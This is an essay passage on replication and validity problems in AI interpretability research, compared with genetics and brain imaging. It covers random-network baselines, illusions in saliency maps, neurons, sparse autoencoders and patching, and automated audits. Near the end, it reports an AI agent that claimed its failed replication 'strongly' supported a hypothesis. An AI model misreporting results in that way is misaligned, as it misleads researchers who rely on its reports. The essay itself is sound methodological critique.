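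Stricter thresholds made replication less likely at these sample sizes, because only an exaggerated correlation could pass a strict threshold in a small sample, and it would usually shrink in the next one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, researchers would need about 2,200 people at the 0.05 threshold but 9,500 with a full correction for multiple tests. Scanning 9,500 people for an hour each would cost $9.5 million, compared with $25,000 for 25 people. Geneticists could adopt a strict threshold because genotyping chips and consortia made very large samples affordable. Most brain-imaging laboratories cannot do the same unless funders pay for large shared datasets, as they did for the three in this study.

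These findings do not mean that all small studies are unreliable. Marek and colleagues say that research on brain injuries, treatments, or changes within one person often involves larger effects and so needs fewer people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that moderate samples can be enough for models that combine signals from many brain regions. Marek and colleagues had also found such models more robust than single correlations, so the two groups disagree mainly about how many people these models need.

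Brain imaging has thus recovered more slowly and less completely than genetics. *Cluster failure* came seven years after the salmon study, and typical samples were still tiny five years after that. Results also still depend on how researchers analyze the data. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports a similar test of a technique that measures blood oxygen with light. Among 38 analyses of the same data, at least 80% agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses, with less agreement where earlier evidence was weak or inconsistent.

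### How well the comparison fits interpretability

Interpretability has packages much like the one Fujimura described. For example, the superposition hypothesis comes with a ready-made tool, the sparse autoencoder. A newcomer can apply it to another layer or model and will probably find something to report. This resemblance explains how the field could grow quickly, but it is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

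Unlike geneticists and brain scientists, interpretability researchers can also intervene on every part of the system they study. Whereas geneticists cannot change one variant in thousands of volunteers to test whether it causes depression, interpretability researchers can switch off an attention head in GPT-2 small and measure the effect within seconds. Such experiments can eliminate many of the chance correlations that misled the other two fields. They can still mislead when other components compensate, as the backup heads did in the Mary-and-John circuit.

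Researchers can rerun experiments on public models, so old claims about these models should also be easier to check than the fMRI analyses whose data nobody kept in usable form. A project like the one on the 18 depression genes could retest well-known claims about a public model without recruiting volunteers.

Small samples are partly avoidable too, since researchers can easily generate thousands of prompts. But running 100,000 sentences through GPT-2 small is like scanning one person many times, which can establish a good deal about that person. A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, and interpretability studies often examine only one.

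The strict threshold from genetics would be difficult to copy in interpretability. Geneticists could divide 0.05 by a million because the human genome contains roughly that many independent common variants. Interpretability has no such fixed number because researchers can divide a network into heads, neurons, directions or whole circuits, and can describe what each does in countless ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with those from a randomized network, but calls removing the false positives this comparison catches "a very low bar". Correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the apparent activity in the dead salmon's brain, but interpretability would still have rival explanations that fit equally well.

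The models that interpretability researchers study also change much faster than the human genome. In 2013, researchers could still test a variant linked to diabetes in 2007, and each confirmation added to lasting knowledge. The British consortium took over two years to produce its results, and AI companies can replace their leading models several times in that period. Public models remain available, so researchers can still test old claims about them, but fewer people may care whether a claim about an outdated model was right.

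Old mistakes can also return when new models and tools arrive, as happened in genetics with sequencing. Geneticists had written their standards around one kind of study, and researchers who used another method did not feel bound by them. Interpretability would have the same problem with rules written only for sparse autoencoders or only for activation patching. Requirements tied to the type of claim would last longer. For example, researchers who claim that a component causes a behaviour could be required to show what happens when they change it, using inputs they did not use to find it, whichever tool they used.

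## Interpretability methods tested against random baselines

The dead salmon worked as a null baseline because it had no brain activity to detect. Interpretability researchers can make a similar baseline from almost any model by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. The randomized network has the same architecture and processes the same inputs, but it has learned nothing. If a method produces equally convincing explanations of the randomized and trained networks, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned.

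A method that fails a random-baseline test can't support claims about learning, but passing shows only that the method's output depends on the weights somehow. The result also depends on what the researcher randomizes, which could be the whole network, part of it, its training labels, or the interpretability tool itself.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two such tests on image classifiers. In the first, they randomized the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of a set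 of CT scans whose diagnoses are randomly reassigned. If an explanation stays the same after the reassignment, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The plain gradient method passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed. Its maps did not change in the first test, no matter how much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

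Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input, still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized. But the signs of its pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled almost as soon as randomization began, a change that was not visible from the outline alone.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The methods that had failed the randomization tests produced the maps most similar to that output. A convolutional network responds to local contrast even with random weights, and multiplying by the input copies the input's shapes onto the map. A viewer who already expects the bird in an image to matter sees its shape in the map and accepts the explanation.

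*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much the tests prove, because their outcome depends on the images and the task. When a picture contains only one object, a random network's map may highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test: it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Its original failure still shows that its maps can look convincing when a network has learned nothing, but does not show that they never contain information about what a trained network has learned.

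Some researchers now run the randomization test routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish that, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent the computation.

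### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

Interpretability methods can also give misleading explanations of fully trained networks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) used a common technique to study BERT, a language model from 2018. They chose a neuron, found the sentences that activated it most, and looked for what those sentences had in common. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based dataset, the top ones had nothing to do with songs. The top sentences from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation.

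Each interpretation would have looked well supported to someone who used only one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English sentences. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. But some directions in the activations kept a consistent meaning across datasets, so the result does not rule out finding concepts inside BERT.

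Randomizing the weights would not reveal this illusion, so the useful control is a second dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a version of this control by counting how many parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, supplied each neuron's top examples. There were at least two in every case. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur when a neuron's strongest examples all come from one kind of text.

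### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomization test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on several random versions. One version had new random values for every weight, another kept the trained word vectors and randomized everything else, and a third was the model before training.

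They also built a control on which any method should fail. They replaced every word given to the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

Each autoencoder's score measures how well a language model can judge which words in a text activated a unit, using a language model's description of what activates that unit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

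Units in the random and trained models responded to different kinds of things. One unit in a random model responded to "Stark", whether the text was about Tony Stark, the town of Starkville or a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions. One unit in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely a unit's activity was spread over different words. The spread stayed low in the random models but increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if units came to represent more abstract things.

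A random network can contain interpretable units because it preserves some structure from its input. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of underlying features, most of them zero, and D mixes them. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The mixing has changed, but the output is still a combination of the same few features, so an autoencoder can find them. In simulations, random layers sometimes made the output look even sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in language models.

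The autoencoder is therefore not necessarily wrong about the random network, which may have a direction for "Stark". But a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models, and they cite an earlier study of chess in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are, so a random network may have less to pass on.

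### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each unit is active, and a decoder, which gives each unit a direction in the activations. If training finds real concepts, freezing either part at random values should do a lot of damage. They tried freezing the encoder, freezing the decoder, and letting the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These were the main results:

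| Measure | Autoencoders with random parts | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding units that match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These gaps are small, but the baselines are only partly random. The rest of each autoencoder was still trained on a real model's activations, using 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. In the version with slight movement, directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within this limit, a direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Good scores for this version therefore do not show that nearly random directions are enough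 to score well.

A second experiment avoids this objection because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Three of four popular autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% in a simpler version where all features were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, though the TopK results show that this failure is not inherent to autoencoders. Real activations may also be organized quite differently from these artificial ones.

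### Treating an explanation as a statistical estimate

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that failures like these have common causes and need more than a separate fix for each tool. Their simplest demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights. They recorded its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe on them to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, even though the network had never learned anything about language.

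They propose comparing the real model with many random ones. If B random networks go through the same analysis and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 100 random networks, of which four match the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty are enough to reach that threshold if none of them matches. Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks:

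- For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- For the locations of places, they used a small Pythia model and kept its trained word vectors in the random versions. A probe on the word vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

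Words such as "terrible" indicate a review's sentiment, and a random network preserves much of that information, so the sentiment result does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Comparing a probe with random guessing attributes to the model information that was already in the words. The model's contribution is the difference between its probe score and a random network's.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can go wrong: estimation error, several equally good explanations, misspecification (even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly), and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. An example of a mismatch is claiming that a network computes sentiment when a probe shows only that sentiment can be read from it. Random baselines catch many mismatches, but they don't help when several explanations fit.

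For example, suppose an input X is either 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one containing only B. The two are the same size, so choosing the smaller circuit isn't possible. But if a researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the B-only circuit fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, leaving the circuit that contains both.

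This is why they want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They would also report how much error remains, how much the result varies with the data and settings, and which alternatives they have not ruled out. In the example, the honest report before the extra experiments would be that either pathway is sufficient.

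One objection is that better methods will remove the problems without any statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, were already statistical remedies, introduced one case at a time. Another objection is that a network implements one particular algorithm. They don't deny this, but answer that finding that algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, and concede that researchers could still choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, though reporting the choice would at least let readers see it.

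The proposal is more convincing as a reporting standard than as a solution, because nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations in a large network. Méloux and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Interventions that open an unused pathway

Experiments that intervene on a model can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They studied a form of activation patching that replaces only one direction within a component's activations. Distributed alignment search finds this direction by training it to change the model's output in the desired way.

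Their toy network takes a number x and computes three internal values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns x. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the internal values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third value correctly changes the output to 5. Patching along the direction that combines the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the patch activates the dormant second value using variation in the disconnected first one. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the signal, although the network never uses it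 that way.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name, and a negative figure means the preference grew. They searched in one feed-forward layer, which earlier work had not found to contribute much, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

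| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the full activation, and removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output eliminated most of that effect. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's activations are disconnected from its output in this way, so many such directions are possible. Makelov and colleagues also gave the layer random weights and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had broadly similar effects, and the direction closely matched the one that the name movers are most sensitive to, so they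 present it as a success for the same method.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions in the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the first objection some support, since rotating its coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that doing the same in a real model would mix different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

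Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made the dispute measurable in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They proved that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the toy network, patching the whole state raises the output by 4. The illusory direction adds 4, the third value adds 4, and the remaining direction subtracts 4.

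Whether a model has such a part depends on the model and its inputs, but the training objective determines whether a method searches for one. The usual objective for distributed alignment search rewards ever larger effects. On one benchmark, its scores were typically two to three times those for patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of patching the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared. The usual version also changed the output at places in the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect, mostly by changing what the attention heads attended to.

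Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside every learned effect. By that standard, even the successful direction in the residual stream was somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7% compared with 123.6% for patching the whole state. The comparison shows how much of an effect the model produces by itself, but not whether an unused pathway is an illusion or a real but latent part of the model. Some earlier findings held up, including a pathway that the same benchmark had identified for how a model handles negation. Inside the network, they tested only single directions, and they studied no models trained to follow instructions, so the size of the excess may differ elsewhere.

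### Why the controls were missing

The idea of testing methods on random networks was already known by 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues published their tests. Researchers studying probes were using random baselines at about the same time. Lan and colleagues list missing sanity checks among the field's known pitfalls and advise running every method on a null baseline. A small team can run such checks. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU to train each autoencoder, and some of the baselines that Méloux and colleagues suggest require running the model only once more. When a paper omits a well-known check that would have taken a day, haste is a plausible explanation, but the check may also be missing because reviewers never asked for it.

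In two of the most important cases, researchers had run the control. An early and influential study of sparse autoencoders, from 2023, found clearly different interpretability scores for a trained model and a random one, so anyone who relied on it had some reason to think the question settled. But that model had only one layer, and the difference shrank when Heap and colleagues moved to larger models. For learned directions, several benchmarks already reported the effect of patching the whole state. The learned directions exceeded that baseline, and the benchmark papers presented this as a sign of a better method without recognizing that it was a warning.

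Other controls were harder to devise. Randomizing the weights would not have exposed the problem with BERT's neuron 221, and freezing half of an autoencoder is not an obvious test. Lan and colleagues write that good standards for the field are still "being formulated", which seems a better explanation for these cases than carelessness.

It is also not clear from the timing that growth is to blame. Guided Backpropagation dates from 2014, long before the present boom, and Adebayo and colleagues tested it four years later. Heap and colleagues published their random baselines for sparse autoencoders little more than a year after the method became popular, and Makelov and colleagues criticized learned directions within about a year of the work they were responding to. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with a larger field finding its mistakes sooner. A better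 test would be to count how many papers each year included the baselines already known at the time.

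## Repeating and re-examining published interpretability findings

A random baseline can discredit a method, but checking a particular published finding requires repeating the work or studying the same kind of network again. Three teams in turn studied a tiny network that combines shuffles of cards. The first two published the contradictory, peer-reviewed papers that Lan and colleagues cite in their call for auditing, and the third reconciled the two accounts.

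### Two explanations of one small network

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the possible shuffles of a row of cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to performing one after the other. The researchers mostly used five cards, which allow 120 shuffles, but three cards, which allow six, are enough to explain the dispute. The network has one hidden layer, where each neuron adds a number from the first shuffle to a number from the second and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU.

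Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns shuffles into matrices and multiplies them. To see how this could work, put the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle (or to leaving it alone), which a 2 × 2 matrix ρ can describe. Multiplying the matrices for shuffles a and b gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. To find the answer, the network would score every candidate c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of

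ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹.

If c is correct, this is the identity matrix, which has a trace of 2. Three of the five wrong candidates give a reflection, with a trace of 0, and the other two give a rotation, with a trace of −1. The correct candidate therefore always scores highest.

A representation is a set of matrices that behaves like a group, and a group usually has several. In a network trained on five cards, Chughtai and colleagues found that traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the product matrix in the more important representation, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm.

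*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup, trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards, and reached a different conclusion. It found that almost every neuron responded to a simple fact about each shuffle, such as where one particular card goes.

With three cards, one neuron might check whether the combined shuffle moves the first card to third place. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to third place. The first card ends up third exactly when k and m are the same. To test this, the neuron can assign the values 1, 0 and −1 to the three places and subtract the value for m from the value for k. If the result is not zero, the first card must end up somewhere else, so the network can lower the score of every shuffle that would put it third. ReLU erases negative results, so a second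 neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those. Nine such checks, one for each card and each final place, rule out everything except the correct answer. The set of all shuffles that move the first card to third place is an example of a coset, which gives this explanation its name.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

Both algorithms solve the task, and much of the original evidence fits either one. Suppose the network counts how many cards a candidate puts in the same place as the correct shuffle. The count is 3 for the correct candidate, 1 for the three candidates whose trace is 0, and 0 for the two whose trace is −1. The trace is always one less than the count, so a correlation between the network's outputs and the traces can't show which of the two it computes. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this point for the cosets they observed.

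Chughtai and colleagues had offered four lines of evidence. Stander and colleagues judged that two of them, the correlation with the traces and the effects of removing components, fit an explanation based on cosets equally well. The other two were that the input weights store the matrices and that the hidden layer multiplies them. Stander and colleagues could not replicate these except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even.

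They also intervened on the network to test specific predictions of the coset explanation. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one input should stop them cancelling, and accuracy did fall from almost 100% to 0%. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The most surprising test replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative sums positive instead of erasing them. This should help a coset neuron, which can then detect every failure to cancel without a second neuron, but there is no obvious reason it would help a network that multiplies matrices. Accuracy was perfect and the loss fell further.

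### How a third study combined the explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the three-card example, the values 1, 0 and −1 are the positions of the triangle's corners, measured along a line at a suitable angle. The shuffles act on the triangle as matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, but they also move its corners onto one another, so each neuron needs to represent only where one corner goes. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to an input must have this form if it has both properties that the earlier teams had observed.

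They also explained how the neurons' outputs combine into a score for each candidate, which the earlier papers had left unclear. For the three-card example, the score is

score(c) = −Σ (bᵢ · g bⱼ) × ReLU(vᵢ − vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all nine pairs of corners. Here bᵢ is an arrow from the centre of the triangle to corner i, vᵢ is that corner's position along the line, and g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the mismatch between the candidate and the correct answer. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½.

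If c is correct, g moves nothing. Pairs of identical corners then contribute nothing because vᵢ − vᵢ is zero, and every other pair has a dot product of −½, which raises the candidate's score. A wrong candidate moves at least one corner onto another, which produces dot products of 1 that lower its score. With positions 1, 0 and −1, the correct candidate scores 2, two of the wrong ones score 0.5, and the other three score −1.

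This account also solved a puzzle in the original results. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one representation of the five-card group much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into proofs. Running a small network on every possible input establishes its accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work, for instance by checking one member of each coset instead of all of them. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that used each explanation to guarantee accuracy with less work, giving no credit for anything the explanation left unexplained. Across 100 networks trained on five cards, the program based on the coset explanation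 never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove an explanation false. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation may be correct but incomplete, or the researchers may have translated it badly into a program. Their own explanation also had a 0% guarantee for about half the networks, and they claim to understand only the other half. For many of the failures, they could identify how the network departed from their explanation, so the test had revealed real gaps in it.

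Their most worrying result for the rest of the field came from repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm. The results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their failure to do so was weaker support for it than it seemed. Much of the evidence for circuits in language models comes from interventions of the same kind.

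Although the first two papers were described as contradictory, both teams measured real properties of the neurons, which later work confirmed. But both overstated their results. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" what such networks learn, and Stander and colleagues that they had "completely" reverse engineered theirs. They overstated their results even though they worked under far easier conditions than any language model offers, with a tiny network, a full list of possible inputs and a well-developed mathematical theory of the task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) continues research on the problem by studying mathematically how training leads networks to such representations.

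### The Mary-and-John circuit with other wordings

Later work has supported the components of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small more than the explanation of what those components do. When Nainani and colleagues added repetitions of "Mary" to the prompt, the full model's preference for the right name fell from 3.48 to 1.23, while the isolated circuit's preference stayed near 3.

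They traced much of the difference to one attention head, number 6 in layer 8, which reduces the name movers' attention to the name they should not copy. In the full model, this head divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attended mainly to "John".

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran a broader test on larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used automated methods to find a circuit on one version of the task and then measured the circuit's faithfulness on others. In one set of results, a circuit found on sentences that name the correct answer first ("Mary and John … John gave") scored 0.87 on similar sentences but only 0.54 with the first two names swapped. A circuit found on the swapped order scored 0.94 on that order and 0.93 on the original. How general a circuit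 looked therefore depended on which order was used to find it.

In other results from the same paper, the order of the names mattered much less, but adding a third person lowered the scores of all four circuits tested to between 0.56 and 0.67. Mean scores on a single template would not have shown either problem.

### What counts as the same finding in another model

Testing a circuit in a different model raises a more basic difficulty. The new model has its own attention heads, so researchers must decide what would count as finding the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a finding might carry over:

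- **Function:** some component in the new model does the same job.
- **Position:** it sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Development:** it appears at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** it interacts with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** its weights or activations have a similar geometric arrangement.

The functions of the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit replicate fairly well in another model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues of Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. They found name movers there too, along with heads that suppress attention to the repeated name, but not in exactly the same positions. Head 7 in layer 10 is one of Pythia's name movers, but in GPT-2 small the head with that number works against the correct answer.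 The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a list of head numbers applies only to the model it came from.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* compared the small set of activation directions that control the answer in each of six models. The strongest correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52. They fell to 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when the researchers shuffled the prompts so that the two models' activations no longer came from matching sentences. The models share more structure than chance would produce, but they are far from identical. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studied the same task in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. According to its title, the differences in where circuits sit are due to architecture rather than size.

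Trott tested two of the five criteria, position and development, on very simple components: attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or word fragment). He used four small Pythia models, with nine versions of each trained from different random seeds. In almost all of these versions, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the most specialized head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier. Position varied more, both between seeds and between models.

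Trott acknowledges that this is close to a best case for generalization. The models had the same design and training data, and almost any language model would benefit from such a head. He also measured only where the heads attended, not what the rest of the model did with the information. A circuit for a less essential task, in a model from another company, could easily vary more.

Networks that differ only in their random seed can learn different solutions. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the five-card task and found that the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They distinguished strong universality, in which every network learns the same circuits, from weak universality, in which networks learn different circuits from the same family. Their evidence supported only the weak form. If language models behave similarly, a paper that correctly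 describes one model's circuits may still mislead readers about another model, which may use different circuits from the same family.

Many apparent disagreements about replication may arise because researchers don't state which type of claim they are making. For example, one researcher could report that the Mary-and-John circuit replicates in Pythia while another reports that it does not. Both could be right if the first means that components with the same functions exist in Pythia and the second means that they are not in the same positions.

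### An automated audit of 30 research outputs

Detailed re-examinations like these cover a few well-known findings, so they can't show how often ordinary interpretability work has problems. *The Story is Not the Science* tried to measure this with MechEvalAgent, an automated checker that reads a project's report, runs its code and tests its claims on new cases. Of the 30 research outputs it examined, over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as conclusions that don't match the results.

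These numbers don't describe the field as a whole, because only ten of the 30 outputs were published projects written by humans. AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten were attempts to replicate known results and ten were investigations of open questions. The paper doesn't say how many of the human-written projects had at least one failure. On average, those projects passed 78.9% of individual checks, slightly more than the AI replications (75.0%) and the open-ended AI projects (75.7%).

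The headline rates also depend on a strict rule. The checker examined every project three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of the three runs. Reproducibility involves up to 11 separate checks. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound project in a given run, 43% of sound projects would fail at least one check when the checker made the same mistakes in every run, and 82% would when its mistakes were independent. The true error rate is unknown, but this rule tends to produce a high rate of projects with at least one failure.

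Many of the failures were also fairly harmless. Missing software packages, incompatible versions and arrays of the wrong shape stopped code from running, but these errors are not evidence about whether a paper's circuit exists. One of the reproducibility checks looked for redundant code, and the human judges agreed with the checker's decisions on it only 30–40% of the time.

Missing or broken files are a more serious problem. A published project on removing concepts from language models reported experiments with probes and adversarial attacks, but its repository lacked the code for both. Another, on how models track people's beliefs, included a notebook that would not open. These findings may be correct, but outsiders can't check the affected parts without rebuilding them.

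All the failures to generalize to new models or data occurred in the human-written projects. The paper attributes this partly to the study's design, because human-written code was often tied to a particular model and the AI agents' tasks were not. The test was also lenient, since one successful example was enough to pass.

In the most worrying case, an AI agent was asked to replicate the Mary-and-John circuit. The circuit it found retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent still wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. The paper suggests that the agent was repeating the published conclusion from memory. An apparent replication by an AI agent may therefore add no evidence if the original paper was in its training data.

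Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, with only one judge per project. Their decisions matched the checker's more than 80% of the time. The checker caught 67 of the 87 problems the judges found and reported 51 that they had missed. It took about an hour to check a human-written project, less than a third of the time the judges needed. The checker is a promising way to find problems for a person to look into, but outside experts have not yet confirmed that the problems it finds are real.

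### Testing claims without the original code

*Mechanist* gave three AI systems only the central claim of each of 16 recent papers on nine subjects within interpretability. Without the papers or their code, the systems had to design and run their own experiments. This approach is more demanding than rerunning the original code, and was chosen because rerunning code can repeat the original mistake.

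Human experts then scored each attempt. The Mechanist system received 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, scored about 9–13% lower, and the AI Scientist system scored 31–38% lower. AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, though by smaller margins.

These scores measure how well the systems carried out the tests, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the published claims held up. A system could receive full marks for a careful experiment that contradicted the original paper if it plausibly explained the difference. It didn't need a similar explanation when the results agreed, so the scoring may have slightly favored confirmation.

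The comparison also shows why a failed automated replication is hard to interpret. In one experiment that steered a model by altering its activations, Mechanist tuned the strength of the change on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength, which could hide a real effect if it were too weak. AI Scientist often used up its attempts on missing files and software, and ended with only a minimal experiment. A report of no effect from such a system would cast little doubt on the original claim. Results from several competent, independent systems would be more informative, particularly if they included how often each system could recover known effects.

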